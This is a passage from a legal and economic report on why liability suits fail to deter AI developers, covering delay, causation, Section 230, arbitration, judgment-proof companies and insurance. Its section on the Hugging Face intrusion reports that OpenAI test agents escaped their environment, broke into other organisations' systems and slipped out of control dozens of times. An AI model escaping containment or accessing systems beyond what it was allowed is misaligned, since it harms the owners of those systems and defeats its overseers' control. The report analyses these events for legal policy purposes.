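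Meta settled that August, nearly five years after the investigation began and 34 months after the states sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states won $942 million. At the same pace, the October 2026 suits against OpenAI would settle in August 2029. OpenAI faces far fewer states than Meta did, which may weaken the pressure to settle.

Individual families have also waited. In August 2026, thousands of private suits over social media and children's mental health were still pending, and lawyers were arguing about whether to combine the second and third test trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Courts use test trials to show both sides what similar claims are worth, so most of these families were waiting for the results of other people's cases.

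*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) is one case that did reach a jury. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

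The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's one-third share was about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, almost twice the entire loss, although the jury assigned it less than half of the blame. If juries treated every claim this way, a developer in the worked example would reach the 40% break-even share once victims had traced and claimed for about 21% of the harm.

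Most claims end differently. Tesla won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and many other cases settle in private. The *Benavides* claimants had offered to settle for $60 million, less than half of what the jury later decided they had lost, but Tesla refused. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla had already said it would appeal, so the award was still not final nearly seven years after the crash.

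Delay reduces the pressure on a company even when it eventually pays. A company that earns 10% a year on its money can cover a dollar of damages due in six years by setting aside 56 cents today. Unless the court adds interest, a developer that pays for 30% of the harm six years after an accident bears a cost that, valued at the time of the accident, equals only 17% of the harm.

### Changes made while suits are pending

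A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter limits. Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while *Garcia* was pending.

The timing fits the view that liability already works, but the companies were also under other pressures. Newspapers were covering the deaths, legislators were drafting bills on chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun asking companies how they protected children. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it had changed its rules for referring users to the police. The families filed their suits in San Francisco two months later, so they cannot have caused the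 change, though the company may have expected the suits.

Voluntary changes are also easy to undo. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

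Forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, a coalition of 42 opposed the sale of the company's assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company planned to include private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

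A court order is harder to reverse, and a judge can issue one quickly. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, as soon as it learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Within days the judge required OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could ask for protection because she knew who was threatening her and which chatbot he used.

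## Why claims against developers fail

A victim who knows which AI system harmed her, and has found a lawyer, can still lose her case at several points. A court could remove some of these obstacles in a single decision, but removing others would require a statute or a public authority that can act before anyone sues.

### Proving carelessness

There is no settled standard for how a careful frontier developer behaves, such as how long it should test a model or how much remaining danger should stop a release, whereas jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves. In *Raine*, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and that the model passed.

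A developer can also point out that its competitors do much the same. That helps with a jury but doesn't rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, even though most owners did not supply them. An AI claimant could likewise argue that the industry's usual practice was careless, but she would need to show that a better precaution existed, and there may not have been one for dangers that researchers barely understand.

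Weil thinks negligence law fails completely in such cases, because the claimant cannot name anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan counters that releasing an unpredictable model can itself be careless, just as courts have found it careless to sell a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. But those suits mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, a danger the companies already knew about. Developers could still raise the defence that worries Weil if a model failed in a less familiar way.

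The best evidence of a developer's carelessness is often its own research. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, a claimant's lawyer can show the results to the jury, perhaps to obtain punitive damages, so developers have a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan compares this with litigation over toxic substances, where manufacturers have had similar reasons not to investigate. Regulators of cars and chemicals can counteract this incentive by requiring tests and disclosure. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not remove it, because the company would still prefer not to produce evidence that its product causes harm.

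### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have revealed the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The victim's own history can also make causation harder to prove. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had a mental illness before the events in the lawsuit.

Courts have relaxed this requirement when it would defeat too many good claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could prove that she would have stayed healthy on the correct dose. The court allowed the claim because the increased risk of such injuries is what makes an overdose careless, and such an injury had followed. In cases about missing warnings, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded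 a proper warning. Ramakrishnan expects courts to give similar leeway to AI claimants with strong evidence of carelessness.

That leeway is less useful to a victim who cannot tell which model the wrongdoer used. If a hacker uses the developer's own service, the developer may have a log. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the hacker can run a private copy and leave no record with the company. As Ramakrishnan points out, a developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that form of release is easier to misuse.

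Several companies may also have contributed to the same injury. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a hypothetical Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American company such as Meta. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company is responsible too.

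In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes dividing liability according to the choices each party made. The developer chose the training goal and the data, the deploying business chose the audience and safeguards, and the user chose the prompt. A party would owe more if its choice was more specific and the harm more foreseeable. This gives a court sensible questions to ask but does not determine each party's percentage share, and Hilbert lists the division of responsibility among many parties as one of the gaps that still need reform.

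How a jury divides blame can affect how much an injured patient recovers. If it assigns 80% to a clinic that used a chatbot carelessly and 20% to the chatbot's developer, some states would make the developer pay only 20% of the damages. In those states, if the clinic is bankrupt, the patient can't collect the rest. Other states would let her collect the full amount from the developer.

### Misuse by other people

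Sometimes the person who caused the harm meant to. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for what buyers do with them. In gun cases, they reason that the danger lies in the misuse, not the sale. An AI developer can still be negligent if it releases a model with weak safeguards, but a judge may rule that it owed the victim no duty of care and end the case before a jury hears it.

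Ramakrishnan thinks judges should sometimes do this. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps the much larger number of people who need to fix those flaws. On this view, some claims have to fail so that useful tools stay available. The argument is weaker when the company had a warning about a particular user, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege, because suspending one account leaves the tool available to everyone else.

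### Losses that negligence law leaves out

The limits on purely financial and emotional loss can defeat a claim even when the evidence is excellent. Judges adopted them because one careless act can cost a great many people money. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover damages for negligence, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property.

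Much of the harm that AI agents can do involves no physical injury or property damage. An agent may drain a bank account, disrupt a company's sales or expose private records. A court could create an exception for such cases, as Ramakrishnan proposes, but it would have to explain why an AI developer owes more than the gas company did.

### Contract terms

Users accept the developer's terms before they start using a product. OpenAI's terms for American consumers, effective December 2024, ruled out class actions and sent most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Users had 30 days to opt out. The terms also limited the company's liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater.

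In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. Courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms and often let minors cancel their contracts, but arguing these points takes time, and arbitration produces no precedent for later cases.

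These terms generally do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as someone a ChatGPT user attacks. They therefore mainly obstruct users, who have the best evidence because they have a record of their own conversations. Federal law protects arbitration clauses, so state legislatures have little power to ban them. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment.

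### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from most liability for content that other people provide. Because of it, a victim of defamation usually cannot sue the website where a stranger posted the lie. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer has a weaker claim to this protection, though the developer may argue that the chatbot only repeated material from its users or the internet. Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

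Judges have narrowed Section 230's protection in social media cases. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge held that it covers a company's decisions about what to publish but not its design choices, such as beauty filters and features that keep people scrolling. A jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court went further and treated the app's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. Hilbert notes that federal appeals courts remain divided.

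Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, a company that seeks First Amendment protection by calling the output its own speech undermines its Section 230 defense that the content came from someone else. Hilbert discusses scholars who would deny AI output free-speech protection too, because a speaker has to know what she is saying and no engineer knows what a model will write. Others defend protection by citing the public's right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. Congress could amend Section 230, but only the courts can settle the constitutional question, and their answer will bind regulators as well.

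### Experts and delay

A claimant usually needs an expert to explain what the developer should have done. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the few companies that do it. Outside researchers can query a closed model but generally cannot examine its weights. A court can order the developer to provide access, after months of argument over trade secrets.

Ramakrishnan thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of understanding a model's inner workings. Courts judge careless drivers without studying their neurons, and could judge a developer by its policies, test results and release decisions. But a claimant who argues that a different design would have prevented her injury may need someone to build or test that design.

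The expense rules out many smaller claims. Suppose a fraud victim lost $200,000 and has a 40% chance of winning. A lawyer who takes a third of any award can expect about $27,000, which would not cover $100,000 of expert work. These illustrative figures show why lawyers prefer cases about deaths.

Unsettled law also slows cases, because the parties argue over whether software is a product or its output is speech before anyone examines the evidence, and the technology changes in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at issue in *Raine*, in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any trial. A verdict could still compensate the family, but an order to repair that model would come too late.

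### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in by agents that had left OpenAI's test environment lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in days later from Hugging Face. It has since told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

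Some of the usual obstacles to a claim are missing here. OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the agents, so there is no deploying business or criminal user to share the blame. It also published a technical report on what happened. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, which would be useful evidence of carelessness. It is harder to find a claimant with a loss that the law recognises.

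Hugging Face is the most obvious candidate to sue OpenAI. It had to investigate the break-in and secure its systems, and it may have lost customers' trust. A product liability claim would be weak because OpenAI had not sold the agents. A negligence claim would be little stronger if the agents copied information without damaging anything, because the loss would be purely financial. Trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's belongings, but the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that it does not cover electronic contact that neither damages a computer nor impairs how it works. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help Hugging Face, because a person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime.

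California's computer-access law fits the loss better because it lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But the owner must prove that the defendant knowingly accessed the system or caused the access, and OpenAI can argue that nobody there knew. AB 316 does not help the owner prove this, because it only removes a defence. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

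Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by the end of September. It may be reluctant to because it hosts models from many AI companies, including OpenAI. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

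According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argues that OpenAI's staff knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it, partly because they had switched off safeguards. LASST was not hacked itself, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. To meet this requirement, it says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023. However, the law does not give private claimants damages, so OpenAI would not have to pay for any of the harm even if LASST won.

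The people whose information the agents reached have weaker claims. The state says that in some of the other intrusions, agents obtained employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Until someone misuses those details, an employee has little harm to claim except worry. In federal court, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) would be a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle a person to damages.

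The state can sue without having been injured itself. California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and misled people about the safety of its testing. It seeks a court order, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who received a misleading assurance, penalties for a million customers could reach $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, at $1,250 per violation.

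Even the state has struggled to get evidence. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI objects that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The problem may be that widespread. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a failing shared by a whole industry can still be negligent, as the tugboat case showed.

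### Causes and possible remedies

| Cause of failure | How to recognise it | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No settled standard of care | Experts disagree about what a careful developer would have done | Courts, slowly; a legislature or regulator could set a standard sooner |
| Developer avoids looking for risks | The company has no record of testing for the danger | Probably only a regulator that can require tests |
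| Several possible causes | Developer, deploying business and user blame one another, or no log identifies the model | Courts can relax proof and divide blame; a legislature could require records, though not from criminals running private copies |
| Misuse by a third party | The judge finds that the developer owed the victim no duty | Courts or a legislature, at some cost to useful capabilities |
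| Purely financial or emotional loss | The claim fails even if every allegation of carelessness is true | Courts or a legislature |
| Contract terms | The developer demands arbitration or relies on a liability cap | Courts in cases of unfairness; Congress more generally |
| Section 230 | The developer says the content came from someone else | Courts by interpretation, or Congress by amendment |
| Free speech | The developer says the claim would punish protected expression | Only courts |
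| Too few independent experts | No qualified witness is both free of industry ties and able to examine the model | Courts can order access; a regulator could employ its own experts |
| Delay | The developer replaces the model before trial | Courts and legislatures can shorten cases; a regulator could act before harm |
| Intrusion without recognised loss, or a victim unwilling to sue | The wrongdoing is public but nobody seeks damages | A legislature could set fixed damages; a regulator or attorney general could seek penalties |

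## Harm larger than a developer can pay for

Even if every victim of an AI accident sued and won a judgment for her full loss, the developer could run out of money and leave much of the harm uncompensated. A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance together are too small to cover the harm it may cause. Better courts cannot solve this problem, because victims cannot collect money that the company does not have.

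### The judgment-proof model

An injurer who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did only $30,000, because that is all he can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows from this. Let *A* be the assets that victims can reach. Society still wants to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, but the injurer minimizes

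*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *A*),

where min(*h*, *A*) means the smaller of the two. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses this form for an injurer who looks only at averages. When *A* is smaller than *h*, the injurer stops spending on care too soon, like a company that courts charge for only part of the harm, and a poorer injurer stops sooner.

In the worked example, a $40 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A developer with $3 billion in assets expects to pay $60 million a year in damages without the precaution and $30 million with it. The $30 million saving is less than the precaution's cost, so the developer does not buy it, even though every victim will sue and win. The developer would need $4 billion in assets to break even on the precaution.

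Punitive damages like those in *Benavides* do not help once a company has nothing left to pay with. A $20 billion verdict would cost a developer with $3 billion no more than a $10 billion one. This is partly why Weil wants punitive damages for near misses, when a developer can still afford to pay them.

Limited assets make weak enforcement worse. If this developer has to pay 30% of the harm after every accident, it owes $3 billion each time, which it can just afford. If it instead owes the full $10 billion after three in ten accidents, it can still pay only $3 billion each time, so it pays 9% of the harm on average. The precaution then saves it only $9 million a year.

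Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company owes nothing. If the precaution meets the legal standard of care, the developer buys it, because doing so removes the whole $60 million of expected payments. If courts excused accidents that the precaution would not have prevented, the saving would fall back to $30 million.

A judgment-proof company also has too little reason to avoid dangerous activities altogether. In Shavell's example, an electricity company has only $100 million to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $100 million a year and bring no benefit to anyone else. Even with the precaution, the release would cost society $140 million a year, so the developer should hold it back. But the developer can skip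 the precaution and expect to pay only $60 million, so it releases the model.

### Companies close to failure

A company near ruin may prefer a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a developer with $1 billion left can delay a release for more testing and make a certain profit of $100 million, or release the model now, with an even chance of earning $2 billion or causing $5 billion of harm. Releasing now would cost society $1.5 billion on average. But the owners would either gain $2 billion or lose their $1 billion, an average gain of $500 million, so they prefer to release. If the developer had $10 billion, the owners would bear the full $5 billion loss, so they would choose to wait.

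A successful company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, which should make a profitable developer more careful than the formula suggests. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the prospect of a government rescue has the opposite effect, because owners who expect one have less to fear from a disaster.

In theory, judgment-proof companies might also take too much care. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on safety if it goes bankrupt, so bankruptcy in effect subsidises precautions. Shavell notes that the subsidy matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the worked example, it lowers the effective cost of the $40 million precaution by only $400,000.

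### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

The best evidence that companies respond to these incentives comes from Texas. A 2001 state law required oil and gas producers to buy bonds, a form of insurance against environmental costs that a producer might leave unpaid. Bond sellers charged more to producers with weak finances or poor safety records. Boomhower (2019) measured the effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

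The requirement took effect in March 2002 and applied to each producer from its next annual licence renewal. State officials had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of similar companies that did not yet.

Many small producers left the industry. In the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the yearly exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%.

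Pollution fell too. Departing producers left 65% fewer orphan wells (unsealed wells with no solvent owner) for each site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) fell by 69%, or by 51% relative to the trend in neighbouring Louisiana. The blowout figures are less certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers.

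The improvement came partly from better practices and partly from bad operators leaving the market. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that large drillers' violations hardly changed, while the small drillers with the worst records left. This fits the model, in which an insurance requirement changes the behaviour of companies that could not otherwise pay for the harm they cause.

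These producers were tiny compared with frontier developers, and four fifths of them took in less than about $1.05 million a year. The comparison is still useful because the model depends on the ratio of assets to harm. A small driller that could pollute an aquifer and a $50 billion AI company that could cause a $1 trillion disaster both stand to lose much less than their victims.

Bonds work only if they are large enough. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states the required bonds would not cover the average cost of sealing an orphan well. Governments can also weaken the requirement. In June 2026 the US Interior Department proposed cutting a bond for drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000 (Energy Connects, *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*).

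A wealthy company may also be able to move a liability to a poorer one. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than those that had not. When a large company sold to a small one, the gap was about 9 points. Small buyers also kept more wells producing, so some sales had an ordinary business purpose. An AI company could try something similar by placing its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts can sometimes make a parent company pay.

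Research on underground fuel tanks shows how insurers can reduce accidents. In the late 1980s, the federal government required tank owners to show they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana then set up public funds that subsidised the cost, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. Such funds typically charge the owner of a corroding tank no more than the owner of a new one.

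*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses 14 years of data on individual sites to study what happened when tank owners had to switch from subsidised public cover to private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%. The paper estimates that one state avoided over 3,000 leaks in eight years, a benefit of more than $400 million. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Because the study compares two kinds of cover, it shows the value of pricing risk accurately rather than the effect of having insurance at all.

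### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the developer with $3 billion bought cover for the full $10 billion, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Supporters of compulsory insurance therefore want to make it a condition of doing business.

Suppose the law requires this developer to carry $7 billion of insurance on top of its own $3 billion. If the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution, and charges only for expected losses, the yearly premium is $140 million without the precaution and $70 million with it. The precaution also reduces the developer's own expected loss by $30 million. The total saving is $100 million, the same as if the developer could pay for all the harm itself, so it takes the precaution.

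But if the insurer cannot observe the precaution, the premium is the same whether or not the developer takes it. The precaution then saves at most $30 million, so the developer again does nothing. Cover for the full $10 billion would weaken the incentive further, because the developer would have none of its own money at stake. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard, and it can make a company with compulsory insurance less careful than it would be with no insurance.

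A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This avoids moral hazard but can exclude useful companies. A start-up might easily afford $140 million a year for the precaution and the remaining expected harm, yet be unable to set aside $10 billion. Shavell finds that the best minimum is therefore lower than the harm a company could cause.

The case for either requirement is stronger when accidents hurt people who didn't buy the product. Informed customers pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Shavell concludes that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good in such markets. That argument is less convincing for a teenager who doesn't understand a chatbot's risks, and it doesn't apply to the victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent.

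Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also thinks insurers are most useful where strangers face rare but very large losses. Insurers can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it, charge more for poor safety practices and pay for research that benefits the whole industry. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

Critics of this approach point out that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by checking boxes and hiding information. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes fail and doesn't expect the market to produce good cover for frontier AI on its own. Trout proposes compulsory insurance limited to catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary,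 because that would leave the risk with the same company.

The fuel tank results may not apply to such an insurer. Tanks are numerous and similar, and they leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous. An insurer of frontier AI would have no record of past catastrophes, and next year's models may fail in new ways. It could still require specific precautions, but it would have to rely on experts' judgment to decide which ones justified a lower premium.

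### Insurers' exclusions and Anthropic's prospectus

Some insurers have taken steps to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

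These exclusions mainly apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, but they also affect what a victim can recover from a developer. If a clinic's policy excludes harm from its chatbot, the clinic is more likely to go bankrupt after a large claim, leaving the developer as the only party able to pay. Insurers worry particularly about many claims at once. Car crashes are usually independent of each other, but a fault in a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses in the same week.

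Developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 3% of the harm in the worked example.

In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, published in October 2026 and amended in November, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also said that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

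Readers of the prospectus disagree about what its warning means. Zeballos-Roig takes it to mean that a single insurer may be unable to cover such a loss. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, citing the November version in their complaint, say the entire insurance industry may be unable to. If the loss is too large only for a single insurer, insurers could share the risk, as they do for nuclear plants under the Price-Anderson Act. If it is too large for the whole industry, developers could not obey a law requiring full coverage, so they would have to stop work or the government would have to carry part of the risk.

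Companies list possible dangers generously in a prospectus because investors may sue over any they leave out, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a loss of this size. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the filing also shows that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of an actual loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers adds that the company has given some customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their legal losses. After a major accident, those customers could compete with the victims for the same money.

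### How much the largest developers could pay

Defenders of liability can answer that the biggest developers are rich enough to pay for almost any accident short of a catastrophe. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. By October its planned share sale could have valued it at $2 trillion, according to Beinsure's *Anthropic IPO filing reveals $16.3 bn revenue* (2026). A $10 billion judgment would be 0.5% of that. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which made about $100 billion in profit in 2024.

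Big companies have survived very large liabilities. BP stayed in business after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which it said cost about $65 billion, including fines and cleanup.

But a company's market value overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, so its valuation depends heavily on future profits. If an accident led governments to shut down its models, investors' expectations would collapse just when the company needed to raise money. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would also collect before most accident victims.

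The table applies the model to a developer from which victims can collect up to $65 billion. It compares the $10 billion accident with a $1 trillion catastrophe that is a hundred times less likely, so the precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm a year in both cases.

| Harm from one accident | Yearly chance without and with the precaution | Assets | Developer's yearly saving | Buys the $40 million precaution? |
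|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% and 1% | $3 billion | $30 million | No |
| $10 billion | 2% and 1% | $65 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% and 0.01% | $65 billion | $6.5 million | No |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% and 0.01% | $400 billion | $40 million | No difference |

The reply is convincing for the chatbot cases now in court and for most accidents that cost a few billion dollars. If a large developer pays too little for those, the cause is weak enforcement or a gap in the law, and better liability rules could help. The reply fails for the largest disasters, and it does not cover smaller companies such as Character Technologies, which was already in bankruptcy two years after *Garcia* began.

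### Acting while the company can still pay

Mitja Kovač, a scholar of law and economics, argues in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that public authorities should set safety requirements before harm occurs, because damages cannot deter an autonomous AI system that owns nothing and deter its developer too little if the harm exceeds the developer's wealth. In practice, the developer's assets matter more than the system's lack of them, since victims have to sue the developer.

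Regulation has an advantage here because an authority can act before an accident, while the developer is still solvent, by fining it for skipping the precaution. A fine after a catastrophe would be as hard to collect as damages. Skipping the precaution saves the developer with $3 billion $40 million a year but adds $30 million to its expected payments, so it gains only $10 million. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough to make it comply.

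Shavell sees two limits to this remedy. The authority has to know which precautions to require, and a company that obeys still does not pay for the remaining harm. Under a rule requiring the precaution, the developer would spend $40 million on it and expect to pay $30 million in damages. It would still go ahead with the release, which earns it $100 million and costs society $140 million.

An authority also has to find violations. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* (2011) that many owners of fuel tanks ignored safety rules because regulators could not monitor every firm, and that insurers could do better. Inspectors could visit every frontier AI developer because there are only a handful, but judging whether a company has tested a new model properly is much harder than checking a tank for rust.

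## Repairing liability law instead of regulating

The second-best argument for AI safety regulation is weaker if a legislature can repair liability law instead. Some reformers would raise the damages for victims who win in court, while others would make it easier for victims to win. Four nonprofits have gone further and asked a judge to stop frontier development before it does more harm.

### Larger damages awards

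When a developer pays after only some accidents, courts can compensate by raising the awards it does pay. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the rule in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Let *s* be the fraction of accidents after which the developer pays, and *h* the harm from each one. If the award is *h*/*s*, the developer expects to pay *s* × *h*/*s* = *h* per accident, the full harm. In the worked example *s* is 30%, so awards have to be about 3.3 times the harm. An accident that does $5 billion of harm would lead to an award of about $16.7 billion.

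A smaller increase in awards, of a third, would be enough to make the developer buy the $40 million precaution, because it would raise the share of harm the developer pays for from 30% to the break-even 40%. The full multiplier is still needed for the developer to decide correctly whether to release the model at all.

| Accidents after which the developer pays | Multiplier | Award for $5 billion of harm | Award for $10 billion of harm |
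|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | $8.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 30% | 3.3 | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 2% | 50 | $250 billion | $500 billion |

The developer also has to be able to pay. A developer with $65 billion could pay every award in the 60% and 30% rows. At 10% it could pay only the award for the smaller accident, and at 2% it could pay neither award. A developer with $3 billion could not pay any of the awards.

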